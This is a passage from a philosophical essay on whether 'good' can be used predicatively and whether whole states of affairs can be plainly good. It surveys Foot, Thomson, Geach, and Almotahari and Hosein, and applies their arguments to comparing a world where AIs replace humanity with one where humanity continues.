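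Foot might deny even that it matters from any moral point of view whether people kill, but Scheffler thinks she would then have to give up too much. If it doesn't matter, it is hard to see why someone should refrain from killing when it would serve his interests. Foot could answer that the virtues are good for the person who has them. But injustice would then be wrong only because being disposed to it makes the unjust person's own life go worse, whereas what is ordinarily wrong with it concerns the victims. Scheffler is not sure that Foot would have accepted such a view, and in her writings of the 1970s she had expressed growing doubts about how closely virtue and self-interest coincide.

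Scheffler's reasoning has a small gap. Preferring no killings to any is not the same as preferring one killing to five when the killer's purpose is to prevent the five, and Foot denied that a benevolent person wishes for the one. But she needed to explain why not, and no remark about the phrase "state of affairs" does that, so Scheffler's objection succeeds on this point. He traces the puzzle to what he calls maximising rationality, the idea that if you want a goal achieved, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose the option that achieves it better. He suggests showing either that the restrictions fit this idea or that practical reason includes more than maximising. Boyer hypothesises that the objection helped to send Foot back to practical rationality, where she later took the second approach.

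This does not help defend the test sentence, which ranks whole outcomes. Scheffler rescued the puzzle by giving up that ranking and counting violations of one rule instead. Counting violations is a poor substitute for ranking outcomes, because a world with no people contains no murders, and few would think that counts much in its favor.

Finally, Scheffler asks how consequentialism could haunt anyone if Foot were right. Consequentialists who ask how it can ever be right to prefer a worse state of affairs would then be either talking nonsense or using a private language, and neither should trouble us. This is the weakest of the three objections, because confused questions do trouble people. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Foot recalled that someone once said to her in childhood, "I'd take my medicine if I were you!" She thought that this person would do no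 such thing, since she herself had no intention of taking it. She later decided that her puzzlement had been philosophical. "If I were you" is a useful phrase, but it becomes baffling when we try to make it mean more than its ordinary use allows. Foot thought that the same had happened to "a better state of affairs", which has a clear use in rescues and which we carry over to cases like Rescue II without noticing the difference. Scheffler's explanation, that consequentialism draws on a kind of reasoning we rely on everywhere, is at least as good as hers. But since both can explain why consequentialism haunts people, the fact that it does is not evidence against Foot.

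### Two routes to World A

Foot's argument depends on how an outcome comes about, and the test sentence leaves this open. Suppose World A could come about in two ways. In the first, a group of people who want AIs to inherit the earth kill everyone else and then themselves. In the second, couples everywhere freely decide not to have children, and the last humans die in old age with AIs looking after them. The AIs then live the same lives in either case. Strictly speaking, these are two possible worlds, since their histories differ, but both fit the description of World A.

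If the killers justify their actions by saying that World A is better than World H, they rely on the second premise of Foot's argument, that an unjust act would lead to a better state of affairs. On the 1983 version of the argument, they have said nothing meaningful. On the 1985 version, they must explain what they mean by "better" without assuming consequentialism. An onlooker who would never join in but hopes that somebody else will do it faces the same objection, since Foot included what we would illicitly "wish for". The 1983 version would also stop an opponent from calling the outcome a *worse* state of affairs, but the opponent doesn't need the phrase and can object simply that the killers are committing mass murder.

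One difficulty is that World H also contains injustice, since people will go on murdering and defrauding one another if humanity continues. If an unjust act anywhere in an outcome made comparison senseless, hardly any realistic world could be better or worse than another. Foot's examples suggest a narrower claim, that comparison fails when accepting an outcome means accepting the wrong that produces it. But then a successionist can leave out the killing and ask whether it would be better for AIs to replace humans if nobody did anything wrong to bring this about.

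The childless route is a case of that kind. Nobody kills, lies, steals or breaks a promise, and no rule of justice obliges couples to have children they do not want. People are therefore free to act from benevolence, and on Foot's own account they may then think about better and worse states of affairs in terms of the general good. Her argument gives them no reason to stop doing so when the outcomes are as large as World A and World H. This leaves the question of whether AIs have a good that benevolence could serve, which is about AIs rather than the phrase "state of affairs".

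If the story were changed so that couples had no children because a company had falsely told them that babies could no longer survive, the company would have wronged them. Foot's argument would then apply again to anyone who defended the lie by pointing to the better world that followed. The argument applies because of the lie or the killing, not because humanity disappears.

Even on the childless route, Foot allows successionists less than many of them may want. She permits "better" only in the sense a benevolent person uses, which concerns the good of others. In Moore's comparison between a beautiful world and a heap of filth, nobody acts unjustly, but nobody lives in either world, so a benevolent person has no one to wish well. A successionist who says that World A would be better because the AIs would flourish uses the word as Foot allows. One who says that it would be better because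 it would contain more intelligence or beauty, whether or not this was good for anyone, still relies on plain goodness, which Foot would ask them to explain.

### Natural goodness

Foot told Voorhoeve that she couldn't get her "feet on the ground" with ideas like "the best state of affairs", whereas virtues and vices made sense to her. She still needed a general account of what makes a trait a virtue. *Natural goodness* (2001) describes a form of evaluation that applies only to living things considered as such. It starts from statements about a species, such as "humans have 32 teeth", which can be true although very few people have all 32. Statements about the species' life cycle and about how its members feed, defend themselves and reproduce together yield standards for individuals. A peacock needs its bright tail to find a mate, so a peacock with a dull one is defective. The blue tit's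 patch of blue, as far as Foot knew, plays no such part, so a blue tit without it would be unusual but not defective.

Foot thought that moral judgements have the same structure. Human beings act on reasons, so we can judge how well a person's will responds to them. A vice is a natural defect of the will. We also depend on getting one another to do things without using force, so we need promises and people who keep them.

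Like Geach's "good", this goodness belongs to things as members of a kind. We can compare two peacocks, or two human beings, by the form of life they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a fern can grow badly but a trash heap cannot, because there is no way a trash heap is supposed to grow. Worlds are like trash heaps in this respect, since they have no form of life. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* finds four main notions in her account, none of which is the goodness of a world: the good of a living thing, being good as or in something, being good for something, and goods or good things.

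Foot's account of natural goodness does not count against the childless route merely because reproduction is part of the life cycle of every species. She held that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but that this does not make choosing to have no children a defective choice, "because human good is not the same as plant or animal good". A standard for being a good human being also does not settle how many human beings there should be, or for how long. If every couple on the childless route chose well by that standard, Foot's theory would give no further ground for calling the world they left behind worse than World H.

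## Thomson's argument that everything good is good in some way

Judith Jarvis Thomson, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought Foot's address made much the same objection as Geach's. She worked on her own version of it from the early 1990s until 2008. Like Geach, she held that nothing is just good, but she didn't think only a noun could complete "good".

Thomson began with examples in *On Some Ways in Which A Thing can be Good* (1992). A good dancer is good at dancing, which she called activity goodness. A good hammer has equipment goodness because it is good for hammering in nails, and food that tastes good has aesthetic goodness. She left it to intuition what counts as a way of being good. Her conclusion that a thing can be good only by being good in some particular way also rested on intuition at this stage, so it would not have persuaded Moore, whose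 intuitions were different.

In *Goodness and Utilitarianism* (1994), Thomson used the conclusion to argue against consequentialism. In a 1997 paper, "The Right and the Good", which Tucker quotes in *Simply Good*, she told what she called "Moore's story". In this story, Moore starts with a property of goodness, derives the relation of being better from it, and then uses that relation to explain what people ought to do. Thomson thought that the story went wrong at the start, because there is no such property. Tucker replies that Moore needed only intrinsic goodness, not a property shared by everything that is good in any way.

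### Good without a noun

Geach had said that there is only being a good or bad so-and-so. In *Normativity* (2008), Thomson pointed out that a thing can also be good for England, good with children, good at doing crosswords or good for use in making cheesecake. These are all ways of being good in some respect, but being good for England does not mean being a good thing of any particular kind. "Good" therefore has a wider range of uses than "big", which seems to need a noun.

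Thomson's account also fits Geach's own example better than his does. Geach called the murder of Caesar a bad thing to happen to a living organism. The noun "thing" adds nothing to the meaning of "bad" in that phrase, and "living organism" describes the victim, not the event. He seems to have meant that the murder was bad *for* Caesar.

For a time Thomson went further and doubted whether a noun is ever enough to settle the way in which a thing is good. Piller reports in *What Is Goodness Good For?* (2014) that she asked in 1997 what someone means by calling something a good book. She thought the phrase left open whether it was good to read, good to look at or good as a paperweight. Piller finds this overly critical, since books are things to be read, and a book that was pointless to read would not be a good one. But he adds an example that favours her general approach. Good weather is weather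 that people typically enjoy, rather than weather that is good *as weather*, so although "weather" is a noun, the standard comes from what is good for people.

By 2008 Thomson had a classification that covered both sorts of case. *Summarizing a Half of Judith Jarvis Thomson's Normativity* (2011) lists its four sorts of goodness property. A thing can be a good member of a kind, such as a good chess player, or it can be good at, for or with something. The other two sorts are versions of these that are relative to a further kind. Tom might be a good chess player for a child, or good at chess for a child, and still lose to most adults.

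On this account, "World A would be better for AIs" is a complete claim, and we can assess it without first finding a noun for "better" to modify. "World A would be better" is incomplete unless the context makes clear in what way.

### The tennis player who plays chess

Moore had written that "good conduct" is a complex notion, and that ethics must say what is good as well as what conduct is. Thomson took him to be suggesting that good conduct is whatever has two properties, being good and being conduct, and that a good toaster likewise is a thing that is good and is a toaster. To test this she restated Geach's distinction in terms of entailment. Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, quote her definition. Take any two kinds, K1 and K2. An adjective is predicative if "A is an [adjective] K1" and "A is a K2" together entail "A is an [adjective] K2". "Red" passes this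 test and "big" fails it, as with Geach's flea. "Good" fails too:

1. Alfred is a good tennis player.
2. Alfred is a chess player.
3. So Alfred is a good chess player.

Suppose Alfred is a good tennis player and also plays chess. It does not follow that he is a good chess player, since many people who are good at tennis are bad at chess. But it would follow if being a good tennis player were a matter of being good and being a tennis player. Alfred would then be good, and since he is also a chess player, he would be good and a chess player, which by the same analysis would make him a good chess player. So being a good tennis player is not a matter of being good and being a tennis player.

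This is a better argument than Geach's argument about the distant car. It depends only on facts about tennis and chess that everyone accepts, not on hearing "it's good, whatever it is" as unfinished. But it proves only that being a good tennis player is not the same as having plain goodness and playing tennis. Moore could agree and still say that plain goodness belongs to things like love and the appreciation of beauty.

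*Normativity* also considers what people mean when they say only "that's good". Suppose Thomson shows her six pet mice to Smith, who points at the largest and says, "That's big!" The next day Jones, who has just seen a museum display about the sizes of animals, points to the same mouse and says that it is small. Both seem to be right, though the mouse's size hasn't changed. If "big" and "small" each named a property, the mouse would have both. Similarly, someone picking a tennis team may truly say of Alfred, "He's good", while someone picking a chess team truly says that he is bad. The natural explanation is that listeners can tell from the context which respect the speaker has in mind. If your grocer points to a melon and says "that one's good", he means that it is a good melon. You would be astonished to hear that he had no idea whether it was a good melon and meant only that it was a good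 thing.

Thomson allowed that there is a property of being good in *some* respect or other, but she thought it too boring for anyone to ascribe, since everything has it. Even a thing that seems good in no respect is good for use in discussing whether everything is good in some respect. Both World A and World H have this property, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

Thomson concluded that goodness is no more a property than bigness is. Consequentialists tell us to maximise the amount of goodness in the world, but on her view there is no such amount, so V(A) and V(H) would not refer to any quantities, even ones that are hard to measure. Opponents of consequentialism would also no longer have to explain how it can be right to produce less good than one could.

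In *Goodness and Advice* (1999), her Tanner Lectures at Princeton, Thomson gave a different argument for the same conclusion. St Francis was good because he was just and kind, and chocolate is good because it tastes good. If these facts were reasons to ascribe the same property to both, we could ask which had more of it. Thomson doubted that anyone understands the question whether St Francis was better than chocolate. Her doubt is reasonable, but a follower of Moore could reply that Moore ascribed goodness mainly to states of affairs. It is not obviously senseless to ask whether it is better that the world contained St Francis than that it contains chocolate, and most people would have an answer.

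### Good and bad events

The reply shifts the argument from examples such as saints and sweets to events, which the Tanner Lectures discuss at length. Thomson first made the most sympathetic case she could for consequentialism. In her example, Alfred presses a doorbell, a circuit closes, a bell rings and somebody inside is pleased. To act is to make the world go differently than it otherwise would, so whether Alfred ought to press the bell seems to depend on whether the world will be better if he does. That in turn seems to depend on how many of the resulting events are good or bad, and how good or bad they are. So consequentialists need to say which events are good.

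Thomson considered several accounts that consequentialists might give of what makes an event good. The first is that an event is good if it consists in someone's being pleased. But a man may be pleased at another person's pain, and we are reluctant to call that a good event. The second is that a person's survival is good in itself. Suppose Alfred shoots at Bertha because she is villainously trying to kill him. He misses, and she survives and kills him. We may no longer be sure that her survival was a good event, although it was good for Bertha. The third is that one event is better than another if the total benefit to everyone affected is greater. This would mean that I ought to cause you a small loss whenever I could gain a lot by it and nobody else was affected, which Thomson thought couldn't be right. She noted that a consequentialist can drop this third account and say that taking advantage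 of someone is a bad event even when the benefits outweigh the losses, but must then give another account of goodness.

Thomson suggested that no answer satisfies us because there is no such question. In her view, if someone asks whether Alfred's pressing the doorbell was a good event, we should reply, "How do you mean?" We can try to find out whether it was good for somebody, but if the questioner insists on knowing whether it was just plain good, there is nothing to find out.

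These failures don't support her conclusion as well as she thought. A question can make sense even if the first few answers to it are wrong. The example of cruel pleasure may even count against her, because anyone who rejects hedonism on the ground that such pleasure is not a good event seems to know what a good event is. Thomson wrote only that the example strikes us this way insofar as we have intuitions about good events at all. She could say that we are really judging the man to be vicious. But people make similar judgements where nobody is vicious. Many would think it a bad event if an avalanche killed a hermit, for example. Thomson would reply that it was bad for the hermit, but the dispute is about whether that is all they mean.

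### Kinds that fix a standard

Thomson's account of goodness-fixing kinds shows most clearly why she refuses to speak of good events or states of affairs as such. A kind K is goodness-fixing if there is such a property as being good as a K. *Summarizing a Half of Judith Jarvis Thomson's Normativity* quotes her statement in *Normativity* that "what being a K is itself sets the standards" for a good one. An umbrella is an easy example, because anyone who knows what an umbrella is knows that a good one keeps the rain off and doesn't turn inside out in a breeze. A pancreas is another, because it has a function in the body and a good one performs it well. In the Tanner Lectures, Thomson described a good fountain pen as one that does not leak, has a smooth nib and holds enough ink for several pages. In general, she said, it "would serve well the typical purposes" of people who want fountain pens.

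"Pebble" is not what Thomson calls a goodness-fixing kind, because being a pebble sets no standard for being good as a pebble. Lenman (2018), in *Thomson on Goodness*, explains that some pebbles are good for skimming across water, but that this is not being good as a pebble. The same is true of smudges. On Thomson's view, "state of affairs" and "world" are not goodness-fixing kinds either, so there is no such thing as being good as a state of affairs. Nor is "act", but she allowed that an act can be morally good, for example by being just or generous. She made no such allowance for states of affairs.

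Thomson could still say that a state of affairs is good *for* someone, and presumably would have said so of World A. Replacing humanity might be good for AIs, bad for people who wanted grandchildren, and good for use as an example in philosophy. But in her view, nobody could then ask whether it was good as a state of affairs.

Lenman doubts that Thomson drew the line between the two sorts of kind in the right place. She held that a good tiger is a well-grown one, by which she meant physically fit. He suspects that tigers are more like pebbles than like lawnmowers. A zookeeper buying a tiger will want a healthy one, but that is a fact about what is good for zookeepers. Nobody wants a smallpox virus, and he sees no interesting sense in which we have reason to praise a healthy one, even *as* a smallpox virus.

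Human beings are the hardest case for Thomson's view. She wrote that human beings, unlike tigers, can act morally well or badly, "and that is why their being good" as human beings consists in acting morally well. Lenman calls this an enormous step and is not convinced that it follows. Human beings are not *for* acting well in the way that a lawnmower is for mowing lawns. They can also sing well or badly, but nobody infers that a good human being is one who sings well. So Thomson needed a further reason for picking out morality, and it is hard to see how she could get one merely from what a human being is.

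Lenman then argues that if "human being" can fix a standard, so can "state of affairs". Suppose that George and Joy are very good people whose marriage makes them both very happy. Nearly everyone would say that their happiness is a good thing. It is bad for George's embittered rival Algernon, who also loved Joy, but people who call it good don't mean only that it is good for George and Joy. Lenman proposes that they mean a just and generous person would welcome it. Even Algernon would welcome it if he were just and generous, as long as his disappointment was not an injustice to him.

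The proposal resembles Foot's remarks about benevolence, as Lenman acknowledges. Like her account, it explains the goodness of outcomes in terms of virtue, so it cannot help consequentialists who want to derive all of ethics from the goodness of outcomes. It would help someone who wants to say only that World A is good. On this proposal, that means just and generous people would welcome World A, perhaps even those who stood to lose by it, as Algernon does by the marriage. This claim is meaningful, and successionists and their opponents can argue about whether it is true.

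### How anyone could find out

Thomson knew that none of this shows that "good" can never stand for plain goodness. In *Normativity*, she pointed out that some adjectives have two uses. "Famous" fails her entailment test, because a famous novelist who is also a physicist need not be a famous physicist. But someone can also be simply famous. She wrote that we can be sure of this because we know that to be simply famous is to be well known. She asked her opponents to say, likewise, what property they ascribe to pleasure or knowledge when they call it simply good.

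The other half of the challenge concerns evidence. We know how to find out whether someone is a good tennis player or something is a good ham sandwich. We also know what bears on whether something is good for a person. If Alfred has a sore throat, hot lemonade will probably be good for him because it will make him feel better, unless he also has an ulcer. But Thomson thought nobody can say what we would have to find out to learn that something is simply a good thing. She concluded that the supposed property is "dark", both in what it is and in how anyone could know about it.

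On her opponents' behalf, Thomson suggested that philosophers who ask whether pleasure is good want to know whether it has the property that makes it true that, other things being equal, we ought to promote it. She considered three candidates for that property. If it is just being something we ought to promote, she did not see why they should use the word "good" for it. If it is being good in some respect, everything has it. If it is plain goodness, then "there is no such property". She concluded that Geach was right and that these philosophers were not asking an intelligible question.

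Her reason for dismissing the last candidate assumes what she was trying to prove. The philosophers in question say there is such a property, and the example of "famous" shows that the entailment test alone can't refute them. *Summarizing a Half of Judith Jarvis Thomson's Normativity* adds that she gave no argument that her list of candidates was complete.

Almotahari and Hosein, who agree with Thomson that nothing is just plain good, don't expect her challenge to persuade anyone. Moore explicitly held that plain goodness cannot be analysed, so he would not be embarrassed to lack an analysis. We also cannot analyse truth or existence, yet we do not conclude that talk of them is unintelligible. If the challenge did work, the argument from grammar would have been unnecessary.

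Cosker-Rowland answers the part of Thomson's argument about evidence. On Cosker-Rowland's reconstruction, Thomson argues that we have at least a rough grasp of the standard for being a good member of a kind, but no grasp of any standard for being plainly good. Yet philosophers have proposed such standards. On one proposal, a thing is plainly good if everyone, fully informed, would desire it for its own sake. Thomson might object that people disagree about these proposals, but they also disagree about what makes a good film, good food or a good person. Her own view that a good human being is one who acts morally well makes every moral dispute bear on who is a good human being. So if disagreement shows that we grasp no standard for plain goodness, it also shows that we grasp none for good people, and if it doesn't show this, then for all she has said we may grasp a standard for plain goodness.

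Thomson might answer that we at least have clear examples of good people and good films to start from. Cosker-Rowland replies that friendship, innocent pleasure and beauty are equally clear examples of plain goodness. Some people would deny this, but some also deny that Nelson Mandela was a good person.

People who disagree about whether World A would be plainly better are in much the same position as two critics who disagree about a film. The critics can watch the film, and both know that the acting and the plot are relevant while the weight of the reels is not. People comparing worlds would likewise ask whether the AIs were conscious, whether they suffered, and whether they loved anyone, but not how much iron World A contained. Thomson could say that such questions bear only on whether World A would be good for the AIs, or on whether the AIs would be morally good. Her complaint would then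 be that what people find is never plain goodness, rather than that nobody knows what to look for, and she would need a separate argument for it.

### Judging the kinds themselves

We can know that something is good in some way without knowing whether it is good that such things exist. A good torture device, for example, meets the standard for torture devices, perhaps by causing a great deal of pain without killing the victim. We can use that standard only to compare torture devices with one another, not to decide whether it is good that there are any.

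A similar point holds for reasons. Cosker-Rowland says that if a doomsday device is a good one, that gives a reason to want it only to people who want, or have reason to want, a doomsday device, even if all such people are merely possible.

Thomson can explain why there should be no torture devices without calling their existence bad without qualification. They are terrible for their victims, and building one for use would be unjust. She also thought that being good in certain respects bears on what we ought to do, although the connection is less simple than Moore supposed. Vossen (2011), in *On Thomson's Normativity*, proposes adding to her account by considering how kinds are related, and argues that these relations can give "good" a meaning even where it does not modify a noun. One might say, for instance, that torture devices are a bad kind of thing because of what they do to human beings.

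Both answers assume that there are human beings whose good matters. The choice between producing umbrellas and producing lawnmowers also depends on people's needs. A manufacturer cannot decide between them just by knowing what makes a good umbrella and what makes a good lawnmower, but can decide by knowing that the customers live in a rainy city and have no gardens. The choice between human beings and AIs cannot be made by considering customers' needs in this way, because it determines who will exist to have needs.

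The standards for a good human being and a good AI don't settle the question either. Thomson holds that a good human being acts morally well. She did not say what a good AI would be, but her account suggests two possibilities. If AIs are tools, like fountain pens, a good one serves the typical purposes of those who want AIs, and in World A only AIs would be left to want them. If AIs can act morally well or badly, her reasoning about human beings seems to apply to them too, and a good AI is one that acts morally well.

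Suppose that every human in World H and every AI in World A is just and generous. Then each world is full of good members of its kind. But neither the standard for a good human nor the standard for a good AI determines whether there should be humans or AIs, or how many of either. It makes no difference if the AIs come closer to perfection as AIs than we do as humans. Superb corkscrews come closer to their ideal than middling apple trees do to theirs, but that doesn't make a drawer of the corkscrews better than an orchard of the trees.

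A successionist might therefore compare people and AIs by a single moral standard and say that AIs would be more just and more generous than we are. Thomson can make sense of this claim, because people and AIs could both be morally good, and it might well be true. But on her view, the greater justice and generosity of World A's inhabitants could not make World A a morally better state of affairs, because she did not think that states of affairs can be morally good. She would also reject the opposite argument, that World H is better because a good human being is finer than a good machine, unless its defender could say in what way the human being is finer.

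## Whether grammar can rule out plain goodness and good worlds

In 1930 Ross distinguished two uses of "good". He accepted that a good knife is good only as a knife, but he thought that people who call knowledge good can mean that it is simply good. If he was right, Geach's examples are correct but show only that "good" depends on a noun in "good car". They don't settle how it works in "pleasure is good", where no noun follows it. Most critics of Geach and Thomson have made some version of this objection.

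### Two uses of one word

Pigden illustrates the objection with a nuclear missile. Someone can think the missile extremely evil and still admit that it is a very good missile. Geach would have to find some other noun for "bad" to modify, and Pigden thinks the only interesting candidates are "weapon" and "artifact". If the standard is efficiency, the missile is a good weapon and a good artifact. If it isn't, "artifact" is as empty as "event". The missile might be a bad peace-keeping device, but people who call it evil don't just mean that it will fail to keep the peace.

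This works well against Geach but not against Thomson, because she never required a noun. She could say that the missile is bad for the people it would kill and that using it would be unjust. A defender of plain badness has to show that people who call the missile evil mean more than this.

Pigden also thinks that ordinary speakers use "good" predicatively all the time. In *1066 and All That*, a 1930 parody of school history lessons, a Good King can be a Bad Man, and anything from a person to an Act of Parliament can be a Good Thing. The joke worked because history teachers talked like that. Geach had ruled this use of "a good thing" illegitimate. Pigden objects that Geach was supposed to be describing how people use the word, and that a theory that conflicts with common usage must be rejected.

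The Good Things of the parody have a standard, though. They promote liberty and democracy, or help make Britain "Top Nation", so Thomson could say they are good for Britain. Cosker-Rowland offers a harder case: most people think it is good that the Nazis lost the war. They also think it was good for a great many people, but that seems to be a different and smaller claim.

A sceptic may answer that nobody outside a philosophy seminar says "pleasure is good". Cosker-Rowland agrees that the remark would sound strange, but compares it with pointing to a child in a playground and saying that it would be wrong to kill her. That is true, but it would also sound strange, because people seldom say what everybody already knows.

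Thomson's own example of "famous" shows that one adjective can be used both attributively and predicatively. A famous stamp collector need not be famous outside stamp collecting, while Muhammad Ali was just famous. She and Geach therefore needed to show that "good" is never used predicatively. They tried to do this by paraphrasing individual cases. "Pleasure is good" might be short for "pleasure is good for you", and "beauty is good" for "beauty is good to observe". Almotahari and Hosein observe that this leaves Geach and Thomson constantly having to defend their view by persuading people that they did not mean what they thought they meant.

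Recent defences of Geach have not settled the matter. Knowles claims that once we see that Geach's distinction depends on what an adjective modifies, it will be evident that "good" is always attributive. Hennig, reviewing Knowles's paper, notes that Knowles does not explicitly address this account before the conclusion. Peters lists a 2023 paper by Casey Elliott among the defences of Geach's position, but assumes the position and asks what follows for belief in God.

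### From the word to the property

Almotahari and Hosein's own argument tries to do without the paraphrases. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that there is such a property as plain goodness, and reason as follows:

1. If there is a property of plain goodness, we can think about it.
2. If we can think about it, we can use "good" to ascribe it, in a sentence such as "pleasure is good".
3. If "good" can ascribe it there, "good" can also ascribe it in a sentence of the form "x is a good K", such as "pleasure is a good sensation".
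4. But "good" never ascribes it in sentences of that form.
5. So there is no property of plain goodness.

Almotahari and Hosein argue that nothing is just good, as Geach and Thomson had concluded, but they do not assume at the outset that "good" is always attributive. Their argument is valid. They add that if there is no property of being just good, it can't be true that we ought to produce as much of it as possible, so Moore's consequentialism is false.

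They defend the first premise by arguing that anyone who rejects it must say that plain goodness exists but nobody can think about it, and in saying so would be thinking about it. So nobody can sensibly assert that the premise is false, though it could still be false. Moore noticed that "it is raining, but I don't believe it is" is absurd to say, although it may well be true of the speaker. This possibility makes no practical difference here, because a property that nobody could think about could not help anyone choose between World A and World H.

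A follower of Moore would also find the second premise hard to reject. They would have to hold that people can think that pleasure is plainly good, and can intend to tell others so, but that the words "pleasure is good" never convey it. It would also be odd if the noun "goodness" referred to the property but the adjective "good" could not ascribe it.

Almotahari and Hosein base the third premise on how other adjectives behave. If a thing is black and is a car, it is a black car, and "black" means the same in both places. "Black" has no attributive use, so they also consider "famous", which does. Suppose you walk past Roger Federer on a tennis court with a friend who has never heard of him, and you say, "That guy is a famous chess player." Your friend will think he is famous for playing chess. If you then add, "Of course, he's not famous for his chess playing," your friend will understand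 that he is famous and plays chess. So "famous" can mean just famous even before a noun. If "good" also has two uses, we should expect its plain use to appear before nouns too.

The fourth premise says that we never do. Tomás de Torquemada ran the Spanish Inquisition in the fifteenth century. Suppose that he played chess:

1. Torquemada was a good professional torturer.
2. Torquemada was a chess player.
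3. So Torquemada was a good chess player.

If "good" could mean plainly good here, the argument would have a valid reading, because someone who is plainly good, a torturer and a chess player is plainly good and a chess player. Almotahari and Hosein can't hear such a reading, and neither could the people they asked. The reading is easy to bring out if we replace "good" with "famous". We can conclude that Torquemada was a famous chess player, then add that his fame had nothing to do with chess. The addition cancels the suggestion that he was known for his chess and leaves the claim that he was simply famous. But calling him a good chess player and then denying that he was good as one sounds like a contradiction, so "good" seems to have no meaning here apart from being good at chess.

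They run the same test on a state of affairs:

1. That you have a headache is a good excuse to leave the party.
2. That you have a headache is a state of affairs.
3. So that you have a headache is a good state of affairs.

Again they find no valid reading, and adding "of course, it's not good as a state of affairs" makes the conclusion no better.

Almotahari and Hosein allow one sort of exception. Suppose people have been complaining that tennis players cheat, and someone replies that Federer is a good tennis player, meaning that he is honest. If he also plays chess, it follows that he is a good chess player in the same sense. Almotahari and Hosein explain that the conversation has made being a morally good person the prominent way of being good. This can't be plain goodness, since consequentialists also want to ascribe plain goodness to sensations and events, which can't be morally good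 people.

### Flat roads

The argument depends most on the third premise, because without it a follower of Moore could say that "good" is attributive before a noun and predicative everywhere else. Byrne (2016) argues in *Might anything be plain good?* that the premise is false, and offers "flat" as a counterexample.

Byrne claims that before a noun, "flat" always means flat *for* something of that kind. A road whose bumps are never more than a millimetre high is very flat for a road, but it would make a mediocre tennis court and an awful snooker table. So "flat" behaves like Geach's "big", and something can be a flat road and a man-made object without being a flat man-made object. Yet we can also say that something is just flat, meaning that it has no bumps at all. Someone might say this correctly of a plane in geometry, or mistakenly of the surface of a still lake.

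A little notation makes the difference clear. Write B(x) for the height of x's largest bump. Then x is a flat K if B(x) is below some limit that depends on the Ks, perhaps ten millimetres for roads and a tenth of a millimetre for snooker tables. And x is plainly flat if

B(x) = 0.

"Tall" and "big" have no such use, because there is no greatest possible height or size. Linguists describe the scale of bumpiness as closed at one end. Byrne thinks "empty", "full", "straight" and "pure" work like "flat", and he calls them all absolute adjectives.

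If Byrne is right about "flat", an adjective can be attributive whenever it comes before a noun and still stand for a plain property after a verb. But "flat" is probably not always attributive before a noun. A teacher who says that a plane is a flat surface means that it has no bumps at all, not that it has fewer than most surfaces. Similarly, an empty bottle normally has nothing in it, and since a bottle is a container, it is also an empty container. So "flat" and "empty", like "famous", seem to have both attributive and plain uses before a noun.

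Byrne points out that the added clause does not help with "flat". Calling something a flat man-made object and then denying that it is flat for a man-made object sounds like a contradiction, but it would sound like one even if "flat" could mean plainly flat there. A plainly flat thing has a B(x) of zero, which is below every limit, so it is flat for any kind of thing. Plain goodness would not work this way, since Pigden's missile could be plainly bad and still be a good missile. The clause is therefore a fair test for "good", though not for "flat".

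Byrne also considers a possible reply from Almotahari and Hosein. They could amend the third premise to exempt absolute adjectives, since "good" is not one. Byrne calls this ad hoc, which seems too harsh, because his own account of scales explains why absolute adjectives should be special. But the amendment works only if there are no other exceptions, and he suspects that there are some. He takes one example, "unapologetic", from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. If Pippa is an unapologetic Catholic and a farmer, she need not be an unapologetic farmer, but she could be just unapologetic if she never says sorry for anything.

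"Sorry" is a clearer exception. "Pippa is sorry" means that she feels regret. "Pippa is a sorry lawyer" normally means that she is a pitiful one, and a sorry lawyer who cycles need not be a sorry cyclist. Adding "of course, she isn't sorry as a lawyer" does not turn the remark into a report of her regret. Applied to "sorry", Almotahari and Hosein's argument runs as follows. If there is such a thing as regret, we can think about it. If we can think about it, we can use "sorry" to ascribe it in "Pippa is sorry". If we can do that, we can use "sorry" to ascribe it in "Pippa is a sorry lawyer". We can't, so there is no such thing as regret. That conclusion is false, and the mistake can only be in the third step. English also has adjectives, such as "asleep", that cannot come before a noun at all, even though people can be asleep.

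Almotahari and Hosein could answer that "sorry" has two meanings, and that Geach's comparison with Greek makes it hard to believe that "good" does too. But two meanings can differ and still be related. Pigden suggests that a good K is, or does, what Ks are required to be or do, to a high or satisfactory degree. Something that is just good is, or does, what *things* are required to be or do. In Moore's case the requirement is peculiar because it does not come from any person or group. On this account Moore's claims make sense, though Pigden thinks they are false.

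Cosker-Rowland explains the connection between these kinds of goodness in terms of reasons. A good knife gives anyone who has reason to want a knife a reason to want it. Something good for Jack gives anyone who cares about Jack a reason to welcome it. Something plainly good gives everyone a reason to respond to it favourably, by desiring, protecting or promoting it. On either account, it is no coincidence that other languages use one word for all of these.

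It remains puzzling that "famous" keeps its plain use before a noun while "good" seems to lose it. Pigden argues that calling the missile "a bad missile" would mislead people into thinking it doesn't work. But if the phrase were only misleading, we could correct the false impression by adding a few words, as we can with "famous". The puzzle is some evidence against plain goodness but not proof, because "sorry" shows that an adjective can lose one of its uses before a noun even though the property it describes in that use still exists.

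### Good torturers and good things

Byrne also questions the fourth premise. Hardly anyone would call torturers or pain plainly good, so listeners may miss the plain reading because it would be absurd. He suggests trying something that could plausibly be good. Suppose someone claims that every source of creativity is immoral, and you reply that love is a good source of creativity. You seem to mean that love is good and that it is a source of creativity.

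Absurdity can't be the whole explanation. If I say that my neighbour, whom nobody has heard of, is a famous plumber but not famous as a plumber, you will understand me and think I am wrong. Still, Byrne's example is harder for Almotahari and Hosein than the honest tennis player was. They could say that "good" meant "a morally good person" when it was said about the tennis player, but love is not a person. They might say that it means "morally acceptable" instead, but that is another paraphrase, and their argument was supposed to make paraphrases unnecessary.

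The headache argument has a separate problem, which matters more than the one about Torquemada because Moore ascribed goodness chiefly to states of affairs. Almotahari and Hosein say it is contradictory to call something a good state of affairs but deny that it is good as a state of affairs. Later in the paper, they say they find it hard to understand what being good "as a state of affairs" would be. If the phrase has no clear meaning, denying that it applies can't clearly contradict anything. A follower of Moore could accept the denial and say that the end of a war is a good state of affairs because it is good, not because it is an outstanding example of a state of affairs.

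The noun "thing" raises a similar problem for the fourth premise. Almotahari and Hosein hold that "a famous thing" just means a thing that is famous, since nobody is famous in a distinctively thing-like way. The same should then apply to "good" in "it's a good thing that the Nazis lost". If "good" has any meaning there without a hidden qualification, it is a plain use before a noun, and the fourth premise is false. They reply to cases like this that if "good" can have a plain use before a noun, it should have one before nearly *any* noun, including "torturer". But they also hold that whether "famous" can be attributive depends on which noun follows it. They would need to explain why the attributive use may depend on the noun but the plain use may not.

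### Inventing a new word

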